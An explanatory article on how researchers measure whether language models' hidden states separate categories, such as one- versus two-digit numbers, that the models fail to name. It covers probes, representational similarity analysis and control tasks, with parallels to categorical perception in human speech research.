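# When a language model's internal representations separate categories that the model cannot name

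## What it means to separate a category without naming it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, before it produces an answer, and anyone who has the model's files can read them directly. Sometimes researchers find a distinction there that the model fails to state when asked. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an example in Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The model's representations of 9 and 10, where one digit becomes two, lie 2.29 times as far apart as those of other neighbouring numbers do on average. Yet when asked whether a number has one digit or two, the model answers at chance. Its choice depends heavily on the order in which the two options are listed, and averaging over both orders gives each answer about half the weight. The model still picks the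 larger of two numbers correctly at least 99.9% of the time, so the failure is not a general weakness with numbers.

Most of the direct evidence on this kind of mismatch dates from 2026, and much of it comes from preprints (papers posted before peer review) on small open models. Closed commercial models return only text, so outside researchers cannot examine their internal representations.

### From text to hidden states to an answer

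A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The cuts can fall in places a human reader wouldn't notice. Cacioli found that Gemma and Qwen, open models from Google and Alibaba, encode "9" as one token and "10" as two, while Meta's Llama 3 encodes each as one.

The model then gives every token a starting vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers in models of this size. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector. A component called attention lets each token's vector take in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 hidden states. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures the hidden states at the prompt's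 last token because they can include information from the whole question before the model starts to reply.

The next word comes from only one of those 640 vectors, the last token's state after the last layer. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how this final step develops during training, describes the state as the sum of the starting vector and all the layers' outputs, after a final normalization. The model multiplies this vector, h, by a readout matrix that has one row, w, for each token in the vocabulary:

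logit of a token = w · h

A logit is a raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, which the model uses to pick a token. The model then adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure. Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable* that a test of a text-only model always feeds in language and gets back language or probabilities over it. Any ability being tested has to be shown through those inputs and outputs.

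A small example shows that a model can, without contradiction, separate two groups internally and give both the same answer. If the options are A and B, the model's preference for A is the difference between the two logits, which equals (w_A − w_B) · h. Suppose the hidden state h has only two dimensions, with one-digit inputs at (3, 1) and two-digit inputs at (−3, 1), and w_A − w_B is (0, 2). The preference for A is then 2 in both cases. The two groups are six units apart but receive the same answer because they differ only along a direction that the readout ignores for this question. Real models can also lose a distinction in other ways. For example, information about it may never get from the number's own token to the end of the prompt.

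### Category, separation, verbal report

A category here is a set of inputs that share some property, with a rule for membership that doesn't depend on the model. "Numbers below 10" has a very clear rule, but other categories need more detailed ones. Choo and colleagues classify users' requests partly by whether they change anything in the outside world. They go by the explicit verb, so "find a hotel" counts only as observation even if the user means to book one. A model can mislabel such a request because it hasn't picked up the researchers' rule from the prompt, which is much less likely with "numbers below 10".

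Separation means that inputs of different categories occupy distinguishable regions of hidden-state space. Researchers establish it by comparing distances, as with 9 and 10, or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the category from hidden states while the model stays frozen. If the probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the category is decodable. Neither method shows that the model uses the information or has a concept of the category. The length of a number is a property of the written string, so a model's states could encode that "10" is longer than "9" without the model understanding place value. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) claims only "vehicle-level signals", meaning that an activation state differs from matched controls, and makes no claim about meaning or knowledge. The title of Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), *LLMs Know More About Numbers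 than They Can Say*, makes a stronger claim, but the word "know" rests on what probes can decode.

The verbal report is the model's answer when someone asks for the category, either in its own words or as a choice between worded options. These two ways of asking can give different results. Cárdenas Piepereit gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects. For some objects, a model failed to produce the name but, when given the name, picked the right description out of four. The paper compares this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but only as an analogy. A claim that a model "failed to name" something therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers asked.

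A dissociation occurs when a model's hidden states separate a category but the model fails to name it in its verbal reports on the same inputs.

### Four possible outcomes

A model's representations may or may not separate two categories, and the model may or may not name them correctly, which gives four combinations. Choo and colleagues counted all four for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 920 requests. Each request had three two-way labels, and a result counted as correct only if all three were right. Because separation can't be measured on a single request, the count uses whether the probe labelled each request correctly. The paper reports that only the probe was correct on 29.6% of requests and only the model's answer on 3.6%. Given the overall accuracies of 94.0% for the probe and 68.0% for the answers, both were correct on 64.4% and neither on 2.4%.

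| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe correct** | Separated and named: 64.5% | Separated, not named: 29.6% |
| **Probe wrong** | Named, no separation found: 3.6% | Neither: 2.4% |

A dissociation would show up in the top right cell. In the bottom left cell, the model's answers beat the probe. If a model's choice between A and B reliably tracks a category, then (w_A − w_B) · h tracks it too, so the final hidden state under that prompt must separate the category along at least that direction. A probe that does worse than the answers was therefore applied to the wrong layer or a different prompt, or was designed to detect the wrong kind of pattern. The model may also have reached its answers by an unexpected route. Trott illustrates the general point with the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment of a giant lookup table, which would return correct replies without the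 internal workings one would expect behind them.

The table also shows why one measurement is not enough. A probe with 95% accuracy is not evidence of a dissociation if the model's answers are also 95% correct, and neither are chance-level answers if the model never represents the category. Both measurements must also come from the same model. In the digit study, all six models have the extra distance at 10 but only Gemma and Qwen report the category, so pairing Gemma's hidden states with Mistral's answers would describe a dissociation that belongs to neither model.

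When studies compare hidden states and answers on "the same inputs," the item is usually the same but the surrounding text is different. Cacioli used one set of sentences to measure distances and another for the naming questions. Yuchi and colleagues read hidden states from a bare question but took the answers from a prompt that also contained a worked example. Cárdenas Piepereit sorted the objects with one set of prompts and measured hidden states with another. There are good reasons for this, such as keeping the sorting from contaminating the measurement, but it means that the hidden state in which researchers found the category is often not the one that produced the wrong answer.

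### What "cannot name" can mean

The weakest reading of "cannot name" is that the model fails under the prompts the researchers tried. Nearly all the published evidence is of this kind. Cacioli tried three wordings ("small/large", "single-digit/multi-digit" and "one digit/two digits"), and Mistral and Llama failed with all three. Choo and colleagues used one fixed prompt with four labelled examples, and they say the gap they found does not show that the models could never express the labels under other prompts or after training.

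A much stronger reading is that no prompt would get the model to report the category. It is hard to see how testing could establish this, since a single success would refute it however many prompts had failed before. Results from Yuchi and colleagues show the risk of inferring this claim from the weaker one. They asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. After one worked example, the models got 50–70% right, while probes on the same comparisons reached 93.5–98.9%. But the models' accuracy rose when the prompt contained more examples. With only one, two of the models had almost always chosen the second number regardless of its value, and further tests suggested that they were copying the example's surface form.

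The same paper gives fairly direct evidence against another possible meaning of "cannot name", that the model fails even after training on the task. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the comparison questions) raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, removing about four fifths of the errors. This rules out a permanent inability for this task and these seven models, so "cannot say" in a title is best read as "did not say when asked this way". The original finding still stands, because fine-tuning changes the model, and before training, the model separated what it could not report. Fine-tuning may have connected the answer to information already in the hidden states or taught the models a new way to do the comparison, and the result doesn't settle which.

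In all three readings, the model cannot name the category. Trained concealment is different, because a developer could train a model to withhold or misstate a category that it can label. The model would still be able to derive the label from its hidden state, but training would have changed its final answer. Nothing suggests that anyone trained Mistral to hide the length of numbers.

A model's wrong answers can help show whether a category reaches its output. Accuracy far below chance suggests that it does, because a model that gives the wrong category every time carries as much information in its answers as one that is always right, and swapping the labels would correct it. Mistral's answers depended on the position of the options and hardly at all on the number. This result is not conclusive, since a model trained to answer at random would look the same. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization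 Tells* (2026) trained separate probes for a model's knowledge of whether a maths problem is solvable and for what the model says about it. Both kinds of probe did well above chance, and they found distinct directions in the hidden states. That doesn't help much in telling whether the link between knowing and saying is missing or was trained away, since one would expect two directions in either case.

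### Two origins of the question

Psychologists ran into a related problem with people. Phonemes are the units of sound that distinguish words, such as b and d. In *The Discrimination of Speech Sounds Within and Across Phoneme Boundaries*, Liberman, Harris and colleagues (1957) asked whether listeners tell two sounds apart more easily when they belong to different phonemes than when they belong to the same one, even if the acoustic difference is equal.

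Research on this question uses two tasks. In identification, a listener hears one sound and chooses a label for it, while in discrimination, a listener compares sounds and doesn't have to label them. Kutlu, Chiu and McMurray (2022), in *Moving away from deficiency models*, illustrate the classic result with voice onset time, the delay between the release of a consonant and the start of vocal-cord vibration. In English, it is near 0 milliseconds for b and near 60 for p, with the boundary at about 20. Listeners were poor at telling 40 from 60 milliseconds, both heard as p, but good at telling 10 from 30, although both pairs differ by 20 milliseconds. Psychologists call this pattern, in which identification predicts discrimination, categorical perception. Because the discrimination task seemed to need no labels, many concluded that the categories had changed how people hear the sounds.

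That conclusion now looks doubtful. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, reviews fifty years of experiments and argues that the effect is an artifact of the tasks and that listeners encode sounds largely continuously. One suspect task is a common discrimination test in which the listener hears two different sounds and then a third that matches one of them. The listener has to hold the earlier sounds in memory and may well remember labels for them, in which case the results depend partly on labelling.

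Identification tasks can also mislead, because someone who hears a sound as 60% b-like and always answers with the likelier option will produce a perfectly sharp boundary even though their impression is gradual. Kutlu and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment that found a similar pattern. Listeners heard words on a scale from "beach" to "peach" and clicked on a picture. Even when they clicked on the beach, they looked more at the peach as the voice onset time lengthened. Researchers now also find differences between people. *Consistency in phonetic categorization predicts successful speech-in-noise perception* describes some listeners as more gradient and others as more discrete.

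In humans, labels can change sharply where the encoding changes gradually. Mistral shows the reverse, with a jump in the encoding where the labels stay flat. In both cases, the labels are a poor guide to the encoding. Psychologists mostly have to infer the encoding from behaviour, whereas hidden states can be measured directly. Cacioli argues on this basis that a jump in the geometry can count as categorical perception even when the model fails at identification. That stretches a definition built on two behavioural tasks, and one can accept the measured distances without calling the result categorical perception.

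The other origin is language-model research, which gradually showed that a model's answer to a prompt can understate what the model encodes. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) showed this without examining the model's hidden states, by comparing its answers about sentences with the probabilities it assigns to them. Other studies read the hidden states directly. According to a short history by Choo and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that internal states track whether a statement is true even when the output is confidently false. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found factual knowledge in hidden states that often fails to appear in generated text. Most of this earlier work dealt with a single property, such as truth or confidence. The 2026 studies extend the question to categories with more structure, such as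 the length of a number or the kind of help a request calls for.

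## Measuring categories by distances between hidden states

Distances between hidden states are easier to interpret than a single hidden state. If a model separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, its hidden states for 9 and 10 should be further apart than the small difference between the numbers would suggest. Representational similarity analysis can test for this. Neuroscientists developed it to check theories about the brain against recordings of brain activity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure that needs only one vector per input, so it also works on hidden states.

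### From sentences to a dissimilarity matrix

The researcher first picks inputs on both sides of the suspected boundary. For the boundary at 10, Cacioli used the 17 whole numbers from 4 to 20. A hidden state also reflects the words around the number, so each number goes into several template sentences, called carrier sentences, such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". Cacioli wrote eight templates and used four of them to measure distances. The researcher runs the sentences through the model, extracts the hidden states at each layer, and averages them over the sentences to get one vector per number per layer.

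Next come the distances. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors u and v and ignores their lengths:

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance ‖u − v‖ between two vectors, and it depends on their lengths. Seventeen numbers form 136 pairs, and the distances between them at each layer fill a 17 × 17 dissimilarity matrix.

A theory about what the model represents also implies a distance matrix, because it predicts which inputs should be close together. To compare this matrix with the measured one, the researcher ranks the 136 pairs from closest to furthest in each and computes the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between the ranks. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks because a theory usually predicts only which pairs are further apart, not how much further.

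### What the theories predict

Let B be 1 if the category boundary lies between two numbers x and y, and 0 if it doesn't. The main predictions in the digit study are then:

- Continuous: d = |log x − log y|
- Additive boundary: d = |log x − log y| + λB
- Multiplicative boundary: d = |log x − log y| × (1 + γB)
- Purely categorical: d = B

Under the continuous prediction, equal ratios give equal distances, so 5 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 20. Cacioli uses this as the baseline because earlier work by the same author found that language models compress magnitude in roughly this way. The study also tests a linear version, |x − y|. The additive prediction adds the same extra distance to every pair that straddles the boundary, whether the pair is 9 and 10 or 4 and 20. In the multiplicative version, the extra distance grows with the log-distance, so 4 and 20 gain far more than 9 and 10. The purely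 categorical prediction leaves out magnitude.

Cacioli fixed λ at 1 instead of fitting it to the data, so the additive matrix can't fit better merely because it has an adjustable parameter. But λ = 1 assumes a large boundary effect. With natural logarithms, the widest gap within a category is 0.81, between 4 and 9. Adding 1 to every cross-boundary distance therefore ranks all cross-boundary pairs above all within-category pairs, and any λ above about 0.71 would give the same ranks. For example, the additive matrix places 9 further from 10 than from 4. A model with a real but modest boundary effect could easily fit the continuous matrix better, so a worse fit for the additive matrix doesn't show that the boundary has no effect.

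### An example with four numbers

The numbers 8, 9, 10 and 11 form six pairs, four of which cross the boundary at 10.

| Pair | Crosses 10? | Continuous | Rank | Additive (λ = 1) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | No | 0.095 | 1 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 9–10 | Yes | 0.105 | 2 | 1.105 | 3 |
| 8–9 | No | 0.118 | 3 | 0.118 | 2 |
| 9–11 | Yes | 0.201 | 4 | 1.201 | 4 |
| 8–10 | Yes | 0.223 | 5 | 1.223 | 5 |
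| 8–11 | Yes | 0.318 | 6 | 1.318 | 6 |

Adding 1 makes the distance between 9 and 10 more than ten times as large, but it only swaps the ranks of 8–9 and 9–10, because the other cross-boundary pairs were already the furthest apart. The Spearman correlation between the two predictions is therefore 0.94, while an ordinary correlation of the raw distances would be 0.71.

If a model's hidden states followed the additive prediction exactly, the additive matrix would score 1 and the continuous matrix 0.94, an advantage of only 0.06. With 17 numbers, more pairs change places, but the two predictions still largely agree because numbers on opposite sides of a boundary also tend to differ more in size. A small difference in fit, such as the additive matrix's average advantage of 0.023 to 0.087 at the boundary of 10, is therefore compatible with a large boundary effect.

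Four numbers are also too few to distinguish the additive prediction from the multiplicative one, because with γ = 1 both rank the distances identically. The rankings differ only over a wider range of numbers. For example, the log-distance between 9 and 10 stays below the 0.81 between 4 and 9 when it is doubled to 0.21, but rises above it when 1 is added.

The choice of correlation matters most for the purely categorical matrix, because it contains only zeros and ones and so has many tied ranks. Nili and colleagues show in a simulation that Spearman correlation can favour such a matrix over the true one. They recommend Kendall's tau-a, which checks whether both matrices put each two entries in the same order and gives no credit for ties. If the hidden states in the example were exactly additive, the continuous and categorical matrices would score 0.94 and 0.83 by Spearman correlation, but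 0.87 and 0.53 by tau-a.

### Testing the fit

A correlation between two matrices could arise by chance, and the usual significance formulas don't apply because the distances aren't independent. Each of the 17 numbers appears in 16 pairs, so one oddly placed vector shifts 16 distances. The permutation test, also known as the Mantel test, accounts for this dependence by randomly reassigning the labels 4 to 20 to the vectors, which reorders the rows and columns of the matrix together, and recomputing the correlation. Cacioli did this 10,000 times per layer. The p-value is the share of shuffles that fit the theory at least as well as the real labels do, and Cacioli corrected it for the number of layers tested. With four numbers, only 24 orderings exist, so the p-value could not be lower than about 0.04.

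This test only rules out that the hidden states are unrelated to the theory. Almost any prediction that puts the numbers in order of size will pass it, including the continuous and the additive ones. Nili and colleagues warn against using shuffled labels to decide which of two theories fits better, because shuffling simulates the case where neither fits at all. They suggest a bootstrap instead, which *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) develops further. The researcher draws a new set of inputs from the original set, allowing repeats, drops any distance between an input and its own copy, and recomputes the difference in fit. Repeating this many times shows how much that difference depends on the particular inputs.

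Cacioli's main evidence for the additive prediction is that it fits better at every layer in the block chosen for the main analysis, in all six models. The agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each layer only adds an adjustment to the previous layer's vector, so neighbouring layers will tend to agree. The agreement between models is more convincing.

### Estimating the size of the boundary effect

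Since a rank correlation says little about the size of an effect, it helps to estimate the size separately. One way is regression. The researcher first predicts the measured distances from log-distance alone, and then adds the boundary term:

distance = a + b |log x − log y| + cB

The coefficient c estimates how much further apart two numbers are when the boundary lies between them and, unlike λ, doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The change in R², the share of variance explained, measures how much the boundary contributes beyond magnitude. In the digit study, this change averaged between 5% and 27% depending on the model, which is clearer than a difference of a few hundredths between two correlations.

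The regression's standard significance test treats the 136 distances as independent, which they aren't, so its p-values are probably too small. The regression also assumes that hidden-state distance grows linearly with log-distance. If the true relationship is curved, the boundary term can partly reflect that curve, because pairs that cross the boundary are further apart on average. Running the same regression with an invented boundary, such as 15, would show how much of the effect comes from this.

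The other measure divides the step across the boundary, ‖h(10) − h(9)‖, by the average of the other steps between neighbouring numbers. The figure of 2.29 for Mistral is this ratio. It is easy to understand and can be used without a theory of how distance grows over long ranges, but its baseline depends on the range of numbers. From 4 to 20, a purely logarithmic representation would give a ratio of 1.05, so a value near 1 means that nothing special happens at 10. If the range started at 1, the same representation would give 0.66, because the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are so large. The ratio also has only one pair in the numerator, so anything unusual about the number 10 itself will affect it.

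### Why training might stretch space at a boundary

There is a theoretical reason to expect a boundary effect in networks that learn to classify. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, consider inputs along a continuum, such as a series of images that gradually turn a handwritten 4 into a 9. Among the clear 4s, a small change to the image makes no difference to the right answer, so the network loses nothing by representing neighbouring images almost identically. Near the boundary, the same small change can alter the answer, and confusing two neighbours becomes costly. They express this as a coding cost, which an efficient network keeps low:

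cost = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

Here x is the position on the continuum and p(x) is how common that position is. F_cat measures how sharply the probability of each category changes around x, and F_code measures how sharply the network's internal activity changes. Both are forms of Fisher information, a standard measure of sensitivity to small changes. The ratio is largest where F_cat is high and F_code is low, so a good network keeps it small by having a high F_code near the boundary, which spreads out the inputs there.

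Their experiments fit this account. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and, as a stand-in for F_code, measured the cosine distance between neighbouring images in a series that gradually changes from a 4 to a 9. Before training, the distances were about the same throughout. After training, they peaked at the boundary, more strongly in the deeper layer. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) later derived the result from cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. They also found that the peak of F_cat can lie slightly to one side of the boundary when the categories differ in spread.

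Language models also minimize cross-entropy, but their categories are the possible next tokens. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes how Zhao and colleagues treat next-token prediction as a kind of soft classification and derive similar geometry from it. The theory might therefore extend to the length of a number if length helps predict what comes next, which seems plausible but would need its own test.

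Cacioli relies more heavily on the theory, citing it as evidence that networks develop this geometry whatever their outputs do. The original work gives little support for this. Its networks learned to name the categories and mostly succeeded, with about 95% accuracy in an experiment on cats and dogs. The 2025 version also assumes that the categories overlap, so that some inputs are ambiguous, but no number is ambiguous between having one digit and having two. The theory makes a stretch at a learned boundary unsurprising, but it doesn't predict that a model will have the stretch when it can't name the categories.

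### Categories as shapes

Most categories don't lie on a line as numbers do. For these, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) proposes assigning a vector to each feature, such as being a mammal or being a bird. A concept with several values, such as the kind of animal, is then a polytope, the solid shape whose corners are the vectors for its values. Three values give a triangle if the corners aren't all on one line, and four give a tetrahedron if the corners aren't all in one plane. Park and colleagues also derive that, in a hierarchy, the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to the "animal" vector, so that making something more specifically a mammal doesn't change how much of an animal it is. They tested this on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

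*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, casts doubt on how much these shapes reveal. It repeats the analysis with nonsense categories, including one that contains toasters, penguins and jelly, and finds the same polytopes and right angles. They appear even when random numbers replace the model's trained vectors. This is largely because, in a space with 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular. Any four points also form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Park and colleagues first apply a transformation called whitening, which pushes the vectors further towards right angles. After whitening, even "joy" words are perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to point the opposite way.

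The critique means that finding a polytope is not evidence for these categories, though the models may still have them. The shapes also describe vectors from the readout matrix, so they concern words that the model might produce, whereas the digit study concerns numbers that the model has just read.

A better test is whether inputs group by category more than chance would predict. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 everyday words in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from classic psychology experiments. They clustered the models' vectors for these words without using the category labels, then scored how well the clusters matched the categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across more than 40 models, the starting vectors averaged about 0.45 and the best layers reached about 0.55, so much of the grouping is present before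 the first layer. Word2Vec and GloVe, word vectors from a decade ago, did about as well as some modern models. For most models, though, distances within a category correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with how typical people found each member. People find an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, for example.

### Input format and word frequency

An extra distance between two groups shows that the model's hidden states differ, but something other than the category may cause the difference. For numbers, the most obvious alternative is format, because "10" is a longer string than "9". If the tokenizer splits 10 into "1" and "0", the researcher has to choose which token's hidden state to use. Using the last token means comparing "9", which begins a number, with "0", which follows another digit. Their hidden states would probably differ even in a model that doesn't represent magnitude.

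A control boundary at 15 shows that not just any dividing line produces the effect, but it can't rule out format, because the format doesn't change there. Cacioli has several controls that test format more directly. Llama 3 encodes 9 and 10 as one token each, so an effect there can't come from the token count. Temperatures have a verbal boundary between cold and hot, but the tokenizer handles "21" and "23" the same way. Invented words such as "blicket", given places in an order, provide a sequence without digits. No control can separate the number of digits from the number of characters, since these are the same for numerals. Writing the numbers out as "nine" and "ten" would at least show whether the boundary depends on the quantity or on how it is written. The problem seems smaller for everyday categories, since Shani and colleagues found no correlation between their results and the words'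 token counts.

Word frequency is a related problem. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) cites earlier work in which word vectors encoded how common a word is, which biased their cosine similarities. Both boundaries in the digit study, 10 and 100, are round numbers, which are unusually common in text. If 10 is just an unusual number, it should also be far from 11, whereas a category boundary between 9 and 10 should not make that distance unusually large. The full matrix partly addresses this problem, because 60 of its 66 cross-boundary pairs don't involve 10. But one-digit numbers may also be more common than two-digit numbers in general. One check is to add the difference in log-frequency to the regression and see whether the boundary term still predicts distance. Another is to place a control boundary at a round number where the digit count stays the same, such as 50.

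### A few dominant dimensions

The distance between two hidden states can depend mostly on a few of their thousands of dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that between one and five dimensions dominated it in the later layers of four older models, including GPT-2 and BERT. These "rogue" dimensions have values far from zero and vary much more than the rest. When the researchers removed one of the 768 dimensions in the last layer of XLNet, the new similarities between hidden states explained less than 3% of the variance in the old ones. They also set each dimension to zero in turn and found that the dominant dimensions were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions.

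This matters for a study of dissociation because a few dimensions that have little to do with the model's behaviour could then determine whether the distances reveal a category. Repeating the analysis with Euclidean distance, as Cacioli did, does not guard against this, since Timkey and van Schijndel found the same problem with that measure. They correct for it by standardizing each dimension (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) so that all dimensions count about equally.

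How much standardizing changes the similarities in newer models seems to depend on the material. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared Llama 2's similarities for noun compounds before and after standardizing. The two sets correlated at 0.93 or higher in three conditions but only at 0.65 in the fourth, which used English compounds in neutral sentences. A researcher can't know in advance how much standardizing will matter, and reporting both versions takes little effort.

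### Averages that hide overlap

Averaging over carrier sentences removes the influence of context, along with information about how much the hidden states vary. Suppose the average states of two categories are 2 units apart. If individual states scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the line between them, a cut-off halfway between the averages puts about 2% of the states on the wrong side. If the standard deviation is 2, it misplaces about 31%. With enough sentences, the matrix of averages looks the same in both cases. This matters because a model produces its verbal report from the hidden states of a single prompt, not from an average over several.

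Measures of whole clouds of points, called manifolds, address this. Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, apply a theory of this kind, by Sorscher and colleagues (2022), to the layers of Llama 3 8B. The theory relates the shape of the clouds to how well a simple classifier can learn a category from a few examples. Learning is easier when the centres are far apart relative to the spread, and when the spread runs across the line between the centres rather than along it. Spread over many dimensions does less harm than the same amount over a few, because less of it falls in the direction the classifier uses to separate the categories.

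Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use a simpler index. They collect all the distances between members of the same category and all the distances between members of different categories, then measure the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The index is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They use an untrained copy of the network as the baseline. In their large image classifier, the index rose with depth in the trained network but was flat across the layers of the untrained copy.

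Averaging over only a few sentences creates the opposite problem, because leftover variation makes categories look further apart than they are. Two vectors that differ only by noise still have a distance above zero. Cross-validated distances correct for this. The researcher splits the sentences into two halves, computes the difference between inputs a and b in each half, and multiplies the two differences:

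(a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

A real difference points the same way in both halves, so the product is positive. If the difference comes from the particular sentences, the differences in the two halves are unrelated and the product averages zero. Using the same carrier sentences for every number, as Cacioli did, already cancels whatever a sentence adds to all numbers equally, but not the effects of particular combinations of sentence and number, such as a sentence in which 10 is much more natural than 9.

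## Measuring categories with trained probes

Distances between hidden states combine thousands of dimensions, so a category that affects only a few of them can be hard to detect. A trained probe searches for the directions that distinguish the categories. It can find such directions even when the categories are made up at random, so a high score needs careful checking.

### Training and testing a linear probe

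A linear probe multiplies each dimension of a hidden state x by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

A positive score means one category and a negative score means the other. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary through hidden-state space. Choo and colleagues find the weights w and the constant b by logistic regression, which minimizes

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

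Here yᵢ is 1 or −1, depending on the category of training item i. An item that scores 3 on the correct side of the boundary adds 0.05 to the sum, while the same score on the wrong side adds 3.05. The last term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the quirks of individual items. Before training, Choo and colleagues standardize every dimension using only the training items, so that the test items don't influence the probe.

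The researcher also has to choose which token's hidden state to probe. Choo and colleagues use the prompt's last token, whose hidden state can reflect the whole request. The model also starts its answer from that token, so a category that a probe finds there is at least present where the answer starts. A failure at the last token is less informative, because the category may still be decodable at an earlier one.

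Choosing the layer is riskier, because researchers usually train a probe at every layer and report the best. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers encodes the category, so each probe is right about half the time on 160 items. If the layers were independent, the best probe would still score about 58% on average. Choo and colleagues avoid this inflated score by choosing the layer on 160 validation requests and measuring accuracy on a separate test set.

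Their test set has three parts, each of which rules out a different shortcut. New scenarios on familiar topics show that the probe hasn't just memorized the training requests. Requests on five topics absent from the training scenarios show that it doesn't depend on the vocabulary of particular topics. The remaining requests come from other sources. If all the training examples that need arithmetic came from one collection of maths problems, for example, a probe could learn that collection's style. Testing on a different collection helps, although two sets of maths problems still resemble each other.

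### Why perfect accuracy can mean nothing

Three points in a plane can receive two labels in eight ways, and a straight line can produce all eight unless the points lie on one line. With four points, a line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. More dimensions make this much easier. To fit N hidden states with d dimensions each, it is enough to find weights that satisfy

w · xᵢ = yᵢ for every i

This is a set of N equations with d unknowns. It has a solution for any labels if the hidden states are linearly independent, as we would normally expect when N is no larger than d. The constant b adds one more unknown, so a flat boundary can produce every labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position (without coincidental alignments).

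Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. Forty hidden states have about a trillion possible labellings, and a linear probe can produce any of them. Even the 1,600 requests on which Choo and colleagues trained their probes are too few to rule out a perfect fit to coin-flip labels. Beyond d + 1 points, some labellings become impossible, but the number that a flat boundary can produce is still

2 × Σ C(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d

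where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1. With 4,096 dimensions, this is half of all labellings at 8,194 points. Perfect accuracy on the training items is therefore no evidence that the model represents the category.

Accuracy on new items is much better evidence, since a probe trained on coin-flip labels will be right about half the time on them. But putting the same items in new sentences isn't enough. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the numbers 4 to 20 in some sentences and tests it on the same numbers in other sentences. The hidden state for 9 probably looks similar in both sets of sentences, so the probe could do well on almost any of the 131,072 ways to divide the 17 numbers into two labelled groups, including one where the first group contains only 4, 9 and 13. The researcher needs to leave some numbers out of training entirely and test the probe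 on those.

Even if a probe passes this test, the model may not have a boundary at 10. If the model represented magnitude as a smooth continuum, a probe could put its cut-off at 15 as easily as at 10. A probe shows that two groups are distinguishable, but the distances in the previous section are needed to tell whether the gap between them is unusual.

### Control tasks

A probe tested on new sentences can still benefit from memorization because the same words recur. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can gain from this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can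 do well on this task only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

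The larger network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. Its mistakes suggest that it combined clues in ways the linear probe couldn't. For example, it labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, then combined them. If so, the probe itself would have built part of the category.

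Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identities being easier to recover there, which is a reason not to read much into small accuracy differences between layers.

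But low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because the best way to solve them is simply to memorize the labels. A control task always gives "love" the same label, while part-of-speech tagging labels it a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, so the two tasks call for different skills. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that hidden states encode which word is present, so success on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone.

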